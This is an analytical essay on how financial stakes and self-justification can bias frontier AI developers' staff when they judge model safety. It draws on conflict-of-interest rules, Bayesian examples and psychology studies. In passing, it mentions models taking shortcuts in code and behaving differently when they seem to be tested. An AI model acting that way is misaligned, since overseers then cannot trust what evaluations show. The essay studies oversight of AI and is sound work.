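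Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 set off an unusually frank public discussion of conflicts of interest among employees who have promised their shares to charity. He had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, working largely on catastrophic risks from AI, and was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company's sales. His remedy was to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, though he conceded that some risk of distortion would remain.

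In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his job might require him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that he took the concern seriously but would accept the equity for now, and might give it up if his role or the situation changed. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He added that refusing equity wouldn't remove every pressure, since an employee might keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

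Another Anthropic employee defended accepting equity, half of which he had made a binding pledge to give to charity. He agreed that pledged money could still bias him. But his colleagues planned to give far more to similar causes, so giving up all his shares would remove only about 1% of his charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his views far more than the equity did.

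His reasoning is a sound case against giving up his own shares, but it also implies that he has a large stake which no personal sacrifice can remove. *NAS on COI* (Pielke, 2010) reproduces the National Academies' conflict-of-interest rules for their own expert committees. Those rules count interests that a person holds on behalf of others, for instance as a trustee, and a charitable stake fits that pattern.

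The employee added that when he argued internally for commercially costly steps, he didn't notice his equity influencing him. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no good reason to take his word for it, but maintained that he was justified in believing it himself. Both positions are reasonable, because he has evidence about his own mind that he can't share with outsiders.

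It can be hard to tell which way a conflict of interest will bias someone. Suppose a researcher has left one developer, owns shares in a rival, and sits on a panel assessing her old employer's new model. Under the rules that Pielke reproduces, interests that have expired and can no longer affect behaviour don't count, so her old job may not be a conflict. Her shares are a conflict, and they give her a reason to find the model unsafe. But if that finding would frighten investors away from the whole industry, the shares give her a reason to stay quiet.

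A former employee who has kept shares in the company has an incentive to judge it leniently, and the company may be able to strengthen that incentive. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, describes agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI later took steps to undo these agreements.

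Critics of AI companies can have conflicts too. A researcher whose donors give more when the news is frightening has a financial reason to reach frightening conclusions. In a partial parallel from medicine, drug companies promoting awareness of fibromyalgia supplied 40% of the annual budget of a fibromyalgia patients' association, according to press reporting cited by the National Academies committee. Funding for AI criticism may be small next to a developer's equity, but a small organisation can depend on it entirely.

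Whether the critic has a conflict of interest in Davis's sense depends on what he claims to be doing. If he campaigns openly, he resembles a defence lawyer, whom nobody expects to be neutral. If he publishes an independent assessment of a model and asks the public to rely on it, he takes on the same duty as the developer's evaluator, and readers should ask the same questions about his income.

### The objection that motive is irrelevant

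People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that the charge attacks the speaker and leaves the claim untouched. Logic textbooks treat such attacks as a fallacy, usually called ad hominem. A proof doesn't become invalid because its author would profit from it. Marcia Angell, a former editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, recalls a milder version of the complaint, in which the journal's national correspondent called critics of researchers' ties to drug companies "pharmascolds". Angell (2016) concedes uncertainty in her title, *We don’t know whether conflicts of interest influence researchers*, but adds that they certainly might.

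The objection is right about arguments. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, one reader accused him of straining to justify a job he knew to be wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith had explained his reasons at length, so anyone could examine them, and the accusation of rationalising added little to the case against them.

Testimony is different because listeners have to rely on the speaker. When Google's spokesperson said that further internal tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch, outsiders could not examine those tests. They could only consider how likely Google would be to say this if the model were safe, and how likely if it were not, and a motive directly affects those likelihoods.

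Most system cards mix argument with testimony. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the published scores, but has to trust the company about how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities and whether it left out any tests. Even a valid argument can mislead if its author chose which evidence to include, so a conflict of interest is a reason to look for missing evidence in an argument that seems sound.

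The National Academies committee argues against judging people only by their decisions and ignoring their finances, because many of those affected can't judge the decisions, and those who can may not be able to until the damage has occurred. It also rejects investigating each person's motives, which would be intrusive and usually inconclusive. Conflict-of-interest rules make that investigation unnecessary, so an honest employee doesn't have to prove her sincerity.

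### How large the discount should be

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much an assurance should change confidence in a claim. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true, as judged before the assurance, by how many times more likely the assurance would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe, so the prior chance that a model is unsafe is 20%. An independent judge rates 95% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones as safe. A judge with a conflict of interest rates 99% of the safe models and 50% of the unsafe ones as safe.

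| | Independent judge | Interested judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models called "safe" | 760 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Unsafe models called "safe" | 20 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 20 in 780, or 2.6% | 100 in 892, or 11.2% |
| Chance of danger after "unsafe" | 180 in 220, or 82% | 100 in 108, or 93% |

Before either judge gives an opinion, the odds are 4 to 1 that a model is safe. The independent judge is 9.5 times as likely to call a safe model safe as to call an unsafe one safe, so her assurance raises the odds to 38 to 1. For the interested judge, the ratio is only about 2, and his assurance raises the odds to about 8 to 1. That still lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 11.2%, so treating his assurance as worthless, or as a sign of danger, is an overcorrection.

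The interested judge's warnings are more credible than the independent judge's, because he rarely raises a false alarm. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's post similarly suggested that a warning might be more credible from someone whose equity would lose value if people heeded it. The participant thought this would matter mainly inside the company, where the person giving the warning could tell colleagues that her own shares were at risk too. But this credibility doesn't make up for the warnings the interested judge fails to give. In the example, he lets 100 unsafe models through, compared with 20 for the independent judge.

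A warning loses its extra weight if the judge also benefits from giving it. Outsiders often suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Suppose the interested judge enjoys the publicity and calls 20% of safe models "unsafe", while still catching only half of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model he warns about is dangerous then drops from 93% to 38%. His assurances are no more reliable than before, and leave a 13.5% chance of danger. So it matters whether the company gave anything up by issuing a warning, for example by delaying a launch.

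Judges may also exaggerate to offset the discount. Cain, in a dissertation on conflicts of interest, asks whether a financial adviser who has disclosed a tie to a stock might overstate its prospects to counteract the warning. If the interested judge did the same and called 70% of unsafe models "safe", a model he called safe would still have a 15% chance of being unsafe.

Adding more judges with a stake in the answer helps only if they make different mistakes. If two such judges erred independently and both called a model safe, the chance that it was dangerous would fall to 6%. If the same hopes and share price led both to miss the same dangerous models, the second judgement would add nothing and the chance would stay at 11.2%. A statement signed by many employees is therefore weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

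The result depends most on the assumption that the interested judge misses half of the unsafe models. If he missed 12%, his assurance would be nearly as good as the independent judge's. Finding his real error rate requires experiments such as those in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010).

### What staff know that outsiders don't

The example so far assumes that the independent judge sees everything the interested one does. In practice, staff usually know a good deal more.

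Staff know how the company trained the model. Saunders ranks kinds of safety evidence, and places a system higher if its developers understand a dangerous behaviour and have fixed its cause than if they have only patched the behaviour they saw. The two finished models can look identical, since neither shows the behaviour any more. The engineers who made the change know which kind of fix they made, or at least know that they aren't sure.

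Staff also know about failures that the company never published, such as a test that broke halfway through or a safeguard that worked only on the third attempt. They may also have used the model every day for weeks before release. An engineer who has watched it take shortcuts in her code has seen how it behaves on ordinary tasks, where it is less likely to act as if it were being tested. Carlsmith, who had written about frontier AI from a distance for years, said that one of his main reasons for joining Anthropic was closer contact with how companies develop it.

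This knowledge can outweigh independence. Suppose an outside judge has no stake but poor access, and calls 85% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones safe. A model she calls safe still has a 12.8% chance of being dangerous, slightly worse than the 11.2% for one the interested insider calls safe. Her warnings are much weaker evidence than his because she raises many more false alarms. A model she calls unsafe has a 45% chance of being dangerous, compared with 93% for one he calls unsafe.

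In medicine, the National Academies committee accepts that a hospital may let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it, because the trial might be less safe without the scientist's help. The committee says such cases should be exceptional, but they are normal at a frontier AI developer, because nearly everyone who knows a new model well works for the company that made it.

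Staff with inside knowledge also have more to leave out, and they may not be free to share what they know. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI in general if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, but that he would need the company's approval to write publicly about his work there. Anthropic can therefore block his account of what he sees at work, but not his views on AI risk in general, where he has no special access.

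If the insider and the outsider both call a model "safe" and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 6.9%, well below the chance after either verdict alone. Their mistakes are more likely to be related when the outsider depends on the developer for access. If the company withholds a test result, the outsider never sees it and the insider has already found a reason to discount it, so both err in the same direction.

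## Whether a financial stake bends honest judgement

In the invented example, the judge with a stake let half of all unsafe models through. The real figure for AI staff would be hard to measure, because for most released models nobody knows whether "safe" was the right answer. But there is fairly good evidence that honest people lean towards the side they work for, from psychologists' experiments on bargainers and auditors and from medical researchers' comparisons of trials that companies paid for with trials they didn't. The evidence that money in particular causes this is weaker.

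### How motivated reasoning works

Motivated reasoning means reaching a wanted conclusion by searching for and weighing evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. In an influential paper, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who hope for a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine these into new theories. For example, a student who wants to believe he will do well at university remembers more of his past successes than his failures, and may work out a theory about why his personality suits academic work. He doesn't realise that he is using only part of what he knows, or that he might have justified the opposite conclusion if he had hoped for it.

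People also demand less proof for what they want to believe. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, use the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description, in which people ask "Can I believe it?" when they want to believe something and "Must I believe it?" when they don't.

A hypothetical example shows how much damage this could do in a testing team. Suppose the team runs a hacking test on 100 unsafe models, and each run gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The test flags 90 models as dangerous and wrongly passes 10. Surprised by the 90 alarms, the team checks the set-up, repeats those tests and accepts the second result. Nine of the repeat runs wrongly pass the model, so the team has now passed 19 unsafe models instead of 10. Nobody has lied, and repeating a surprising test is good practice, but the team made a mistake by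 repeating only the tests that flagged a model as dangerous.

Kunda thinks people can't believe whatever they like, because they also want to be rational. They draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and strong contrary evidence often forces them to give it up. The third premise of the critics' argument therefore depends on the second, because few evaluators could persuade themselves that a model was harmless if it broke out of its test environment in every run.

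Lying differs from motivated reasoning because a liar knows the truth. Moore and Loewenstein describe stock analysts who told investors to buy shares the analysts were selling, and whose emails to colleagues showed that they knew what they were doing. A motivated reasoner's emails might contain no such evidence, because she believes what she reports. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

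According to Moore and Loewenstein, self-interest tends to act on people automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. They don't claim that this holds for everyone or for every conflict of interest. If they are right, people who are busy or distracted should be worse at correcting for their own interests. The supporting evidence comes mostly from other kinds of bias. In one experiment they cite, a suspect's Hispanic name affected how guilty readers thought he was only when the readers were also doing another mental task. A safety team in the last week before a launch is probably under a similar mental load, but that is an extrapolation.

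Psychologists in the 1970s doubted that motives did much to bias people's judgement. They argued that people might reach flattering conclusions because their earlier beliefs made those conclusions plausible. An engineer who has seen her company fix many problems may read an ambiguous test result as reassuring, even if she has no wish to be reassured. Researchers can partly answer this objection by assigning people to a side at random, since the two groups should then start with similar beliefs.

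### Bargainers and the fair award

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge what is fair or likely in one's own favour. In an early experiment, Messick and Sentis told people that someone who had worked seven hours had received $25, and asked what a person who had worked ten hours should get. On average, people thought $35.24 was fair when they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when someone else had.

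*Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) applied the idea to negotiation. Loewenstein then worked with the economist Linda Babcock and others on a long series of experiments about a lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two participants play the parties. They read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and both know that they have the same pages. Each guesses how much a real judge awarded the motorcyclist, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and says what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. They then have 30 minutes to agree on a sum. Every five minutes without agreement costs each of them $5,000 in pretend legal fees, and if they never agree, the judge's award applies.

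The judge had awarded $30,560. Across the experiments, participants playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as much, on average, as those playing the driver. Participants earned more by guessing accurately, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

The results of the early experiments might have reflected stubbornness, since stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to settle. In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer addressed this by varying when participants learned their roles. Some knew which party they were playing before they read the testimony. Others read it, made their guesses, and learned their role just before negotiating. The pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. According to Autor, once the analysis allowed for differences in how the two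 sides saw the case, the timing no longer seemed to matter. This suggests that the role biased participants while they were reading the testimony and deciding what it meant.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original.

Staff at a frontier developer are like the participants who knew their roles first, because they have usually worked for the company for months or years before they see a new model's test results. Timing also mattered in the research on accountability that Kunda describes. People who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. An internal review that begins after testers have interpreted their results may therefore come too late to make that interpretation less biased,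 although the reviewers could still catch mistakes.

In the lawsuit experiments, warning participants about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Warned participants expected the other side to be biased and seemed to think that they themselves were immune. An employee who says that he knows equity might affect him, and watches out for it, therefore gives outsiders little reason to trust his judgement more.

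Having people write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues put business students into 49 pairs to negotiate, and the results counted towards their course grades. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their case before making their guesses.

| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 | 1 |
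| Gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The students who listed weaknesses no longer showed a clear self-serving bias. But the instructions also told them that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, which hinted at which way to move their guesses. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that participants in any experiment may pick up cues about what the researchers want. Writing the list probably did help, since a warning alone had achieved nothing in their earlier work. The sample was small, though, and a few different outcomes would have noticeably changed the settlement figures.

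This result is fairly encouraging for developers, because it suggests that people can correct some of the bias without giving up their stake. A developer could require its safety team to write the best case against release before reading the main results. The team would need to take the exercise seriously, which may be harder for an engineer who has spent a year on the model than for a student who has known her side for half an hour.

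Evidence from real disputes points the same way but is harder to interpret. Spamann (2024) cites research showing that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their clients. He also notes Eigen and Listokin's objection that lawyers partly choose which side to work for. A lawyer who already sympathises with injured patients may become a plaintiffs' lawyer, so her optimism could have come before the job. Similarly, someone who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to build may never apply to an AI company, so its staff could be more confident about safety than outsiders even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

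*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other school districts were comparable to its own, and found signs of the same bias. Autor points out that the answers may have been tactical, and that factors the researchers didn't measure may have affected them. Still, the situation they studied is unusually similar to a release decision, because deciding which districts are comparable is a bit like deciding which tests are relevant. In both cases, people can favour their own side by choosing which evidence counts before anyone looks at the numbers.

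### Auditors and hired advisers

An auditor must impartially judge the accounts of the company that pays for the audit. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* reports three experiments on roles like this, the first with professionals.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their responses. The researchers told half the auditors to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. They also valued the items in the accounts slightly more favourably, but the researchers treated that difference as statistically insignificant. (The published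 test statistic and probability for this comparison don't match, so at least one is probably a misprint.)

A difference of eight percentage points isn't huge, but it came only from a line of text about an imaginary employer. No client was waiting for the answer, and nobody's pay depended on it. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction over its work for the energy company Enron, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Some of the difference may have come from auditors being too strict on behalf of the investor.

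Half the auditors worked out their own answer before seeing the company's accounting, and half saw the company's version first. The order made no significant difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that reviewers can protect their judgement by forming their own view before reading the developer's.

The second experiment tested whether people believed their own biased reports. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated the sale of a fictional company, and each had an agent to advise on the company's value. After giving their public advice, the agents each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The researchers told them to be as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the figure chosen by eight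 professors of accounting and finance.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Anyone who had only been exaggerating for a client should have stopped at this point, so the gap is the best evidence in the experiment that the agents had come to believe something close to what they were saying.

The agents knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. If the role moved both groups equally far, it moved each by half the gap between them, or about $3.9 million. Agents could also bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and the more accurate agents were no more willing to bet.

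The researchers expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price favoured their client, and a third group received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. The private valuations didn't differ significantly between these pay schemes, and even agents on the flat fee, who earned nothing extra by favouring their client, were biased. But the 56 agents were split across two sides and three pay schemes, with only about nine people in each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

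A third experiment, also with 112 participants, paid every agent the same $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Although 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, only 25% were.

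Wishful thinking may not explain all of this. Agents read their client's own valuation before giving theirs, and people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see. But in the second experiment, the role still mattered after the researchers allowed for the client's number, so the number doesn't seem to account for the whole effect. Someone deciding whether to trust an adviser has little need to know whether the bias came from wishful thinking or from reading one side's case first, but the distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. If employees mainly absorb their company's view of the evidence, paying them in cash won't stop them from doing so.

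### What company money does to research

Medicine has much more field evidence on this than the AI industry. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

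Part of the difference could arise without bias. A company that has already tested a drug privately may pay for a large trial only if it expects the drug to work, in which case its trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial. This kind of selection is a weaker explanation for another result in the review, that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own findings, because the authors already had the data when they wrote those conclusions.

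The sponsored trials scored no worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or with too low a dose of a good one. A reviewer who checks only whether the researchers followed their procedure would miss this. Anthropic's yearly outside check of whether it followed its own safety policy has a similar limit.

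Technology companies also fund many of the academics who study them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for research. Among computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This matters to anyone looking for independent reviewers, but it doesn't show that the money changed the researchers' conclusions, and most of them weren't judging the safety of a sponsor's product.

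Some firms that rank AI models have closer ties to developers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI ranked models while selling training data to developers, including OpenAI, whose models it assessed. They argue that such a firm has an incentive to design tests its customers do well on, and that its experts, even when acting in good faith, may favour answers resembling the ones they wrote for training. Their experiment used language models in place of the experts, so it isn't evidence about how people behave. They also say they saw no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

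### How much carries over to AI staff

The experiments show that working for one side shifts people's honest judgement, but they don't clearly show that a larger financial stake shifts it further. This fits the view of the Anthropic employee who thought his surroundings distorted his judgement far more than his equity did. The results are awkward for critics, who usually concentrate on shares, but they don't help the companies much, because an evaluator without shares would still work for the developer.

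Money may matter more outside the laboratory. The participants could gain a few dollars, whereas an employee's shares in an AI company can determine whether she ever has to work again. She also has stronger reasons to get the answer right, because a mistake could hurt many people and end her career. Research on how these motives combine is limited. According to Kunda, people who want to be accurate think more carefully and make fewer hasty errors, but this helps only if they know a better way to reason and can use it. An evaluator who cares about safety may avoid careless mistakes and still have no good method for estimating a small chance of catastrophe.

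AI staff also get little feedback on how well they judge the risk of disaster. Babcock and colleagues thought that litigants could learn about their bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than they expected, and that even then many would blame the judge. A developer that wrongly accepts a 2% risk of disaster will see no disaster 98% of the time. Its staff could make the same mistake for years and still have a good record. They do find out about more ordinary failures, such as a safeguard that users defeat within a day of release, and may judge those risks better as a result.

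Behavioural ethics, the study of why ordinary people act dishonestly, has had some serious research failures. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a well-known paper claiming that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in, after outside researchers found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments. Bazerman, who co-wrote the paper, had already helped to publish a failed attempt to reproduce its main result. An attempt by many laboratories to confirm that recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating also failed. Both claims were about simple ways to make people more honest, so these failures don't refute the finding that a role biases private judgement. They are a good reason to give the most weight to results that other teams have reproduced, such as the effect of learning one's role early, and less to a single experiment with 56 agents.

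Few of these studies concern engineers who judge physical or technical hazards. An engineer can often run another test, which a negotiator guessing at a judge's award can't do, and her colleagues can check her work. Motivated reasoning could also lead to false alarms among safety researchers who join a developer because the technology worries them. The best evidence would come from field experiments that randomly changed who paid the people judging a hazard. One experiment did this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but such experiments are rare.

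The auditors' results can be applied to the earlier example, where 20% of models were unsafe and an independent judge wrongly passed 10% of those. Suppose a conflict of interest adds the same eight percentage points that it added to the auditors' approvals. The interested judge then passes 18% of unsafe models and, as before, 99% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, he passes 792 safe ones and 36 unsafe ones, so a model he passes has a 4.3% chance of being unsafe. That is higher than the independent judge's 2.6% but far lower than the 11.2% that resulted from assuming he missed half of the unsafe models. The true effect could be larger, because the auditors had only read a sentence about who employed them, while AI staff may have spent years at the company. It could also be smaller, because the researchers chose cases without clear answers, and some of the tests that developers run have clear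 answers.

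## Self-justification over a series of releases

Unlike the auditors and bargainers in those experiments, who made only one judgement, staff at a frontier developer judge a model and then judge its successor a few months later. By then they have an earlier decision of their own to defend. Self-justification means changing one's beliefs after an act so that the act appears right, and it could bias the second judgement even if the first was fair.

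Researchers have described several ways this can happen, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A company has a rule against releasing a model if attackers get past its bioweapons filter in more than 1% of attempts. In spring, attackers get past the new model's filter in 2% of attempts. The head of testing thinks this rate is too high, but the launch is close and the engineers have promised a fix, so she approves an exception. As far as anyone knows, nobody comes to harm. In autumn she has to judge the next model, whose filter fails in 3% of attempts.

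### Coming to believe in a decision

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions. The head of testing thinks of herself as careful, yet she approved a filter she considered too weak. She can't take the approval back, so the easiest way to end the discomfort is to decide that 2% was never very dangerous. She then starts the autumn review with a lower standard than she had in spring.

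Festinger and Carlsmith ran the classic experiment on self-justification in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving 48 pegs a quarter turn. The researchers then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer later asked the students what they thought of the tasks, on a scale from −5 to +5. The $20 group gave an average of −0.05, the $1 group +1.35, and students who hadn't been asked to lie −0.45. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, whereas the students who got $1 had no such excuse and came to believe what they had said.

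Applied literally to AI staff, this would mean that large equity grants reduce self-justification, because an employee could tell herself that she approved the model for the money. But few safety researchers would be comfortable with that explanation. Someone who joined a company to make AI safer may find it easier to believe that the model was fine.

The experiment had only 20 students in each group, and a much larger test of the same idea did not support the theory's prediction. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) tested 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It followed a 1983 version of the experiment, in which people write an essay arguing against their own opinion. The researchers stressed to some participants that they were free to refuse, and gave others little choice. Dissonance theory predicts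 that the people who chose freely will change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter. The study found no significant difference between the two groups.

Both groups did become more favourable to the position they had defended than people who wrote about a neutral topic. They may simply have found some of their own arguments convincing, which requires no discomfort. If so, an employee who drafts the case for releasing a model could persuade herself, and it would make little difference whether she volunteered or her manager told her to. The laboratories asked for a short essay with almost nothing at stake, so the result doesn't rule out stronger dissonance in someone who has staked her reputation on a launch. Still, critics of AI companies shouldn't rely much on dissonance theory while its best-known experimental method is in doubt.

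### Putting more into a failing choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. Unlike dissonance over the spring approval, it starts with bad news. Suppose the head of testing picked the filter over a slower, more thorough one, and over the summer users publish a reliable way around it. She asks for more engineers to patch it instead of switching, and builds the autumn model's defences on it too.

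In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive dividing up a company's research budget. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. All the students then saw how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it $13.1 million on average, compared with $9.4 million from students who had inherited the choice. When the division had done well, students who had chosen it gave it about $9.2 million.

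Later research supports the main finding. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled several decades of studies and found that people responsible for the original decision tend to escalate more. Responsibility was one of many causes, and another was how much money people had already spent.

Some evidence also comes from real companies. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. This fits the idea that new managers find it easier to admit their predecessors' mistakes. But new managers also like to take losses early so that later results look better, and some of the previous managers may have left because the loans were going bad.

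Escalation of commitment probably explains decisions about safety methods better than it explains release decisions. It requires a course of action that is visibly failing, and most frontier models sell well. But a filter that users keep defeating is visibly failing, and the person who championed it may be the wrong one to decide whether to keep it.

### Losing sight of the moral question, or answering it too easily

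*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes another process, in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision and can then act in their own interest while sincerely believing that no ethical question came up. Tenbrunsel and Messick attribute this partly to euphemisms and repetition. By autumn, the head of testing no longer thinks about what an attacker might do after getting past the filter. She sees a launch checklist item that needs an exception, as it did last time, and treats it as a scheduling problem.

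For an earlier paper, *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), Tenbrunsel and Messick ran experiments in which people played factory managers who had agreed to run expensive pollution controls. Some faced a small fine if an inspector caught them cheating, and others faced none. Those who faced the fine kept the agreement less often and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

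A safety framework might have a similar side effect if staff start asking whether a model satisfies the rule and stop asking whether it could hurt anyone. This is a guess based on one laboratory task, and written rules clearly help by giving a worried employee something to cite. Still, the result suggests that a rule with weak consequences could be worse than it looks.

People who see a moral question can still persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply, which the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement. His *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) lists eight ways of doing this, including appealing to a higher purpose, comparing oneself with someone worse, and treating the decision as somebody else's responsibility. The head of testing might justify a release by saying that a rival's filter is worse, failing 5% of the time, and that the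 chief executive makes the final decision.

Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested in 1975 how sharing responsibility affects punishment. Participants chose the strength of fake electric shocks to punish other people for poor decisions. They chose stronger shocks if they thought a machine would average their choice with those of two other participants. A release decision that passes through testers, an advisory group and a chief executive spreads responsibility in a similar way, though it also gives more people a chance to catch a mistake.

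Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, surveyed 246 staff at three American prisons that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams accepted such justifications more than guards who took no part. The job may have changed their views, or guards who already held those views may have been more likely to volunteer.

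A bigger difficulty is that Bandura's list gives no way to tell a good reason from an excuse. The Week's *Anthropic* cites a former employee who told *The Washington Post* that many staff believe they are building AI to benefit all humanity, and therefore think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power. This is an appeal to a higher purpose, but it might also be correct. Anyone who calls it disengagement has to show that the reasoning is bad.

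### How an exception becomes the standard

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) asks why NASA kept flying with a joint it knew had problems.

Engineers first found damage to a ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design didn't allow for any. They worked out what had happened, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved further flights. When they found worse damage later, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a standard becomes the new standard because nothing bad followed. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's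 procedures, and the warning signs were much less clear at the time than they look now. She rejects the popular view that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, gave an example in his appendix to its report. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a ring. NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three, because the ring could have survived three times as much damage. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant engineers didn't understand the joint.

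In the invented company, normalization happens when the whole team starts to treat 2% as the usual failure rate and compares the autumn model's 3% with that instead of the written limit of 1%. This can happen even if nobody feels discomfort or has a past decision to defend. An engineer who joined in the summer will learn from her colleagues that 2% is normal. Replacing the head of testing might therefore stop an escalation, but it wouldn't restore the old standard.

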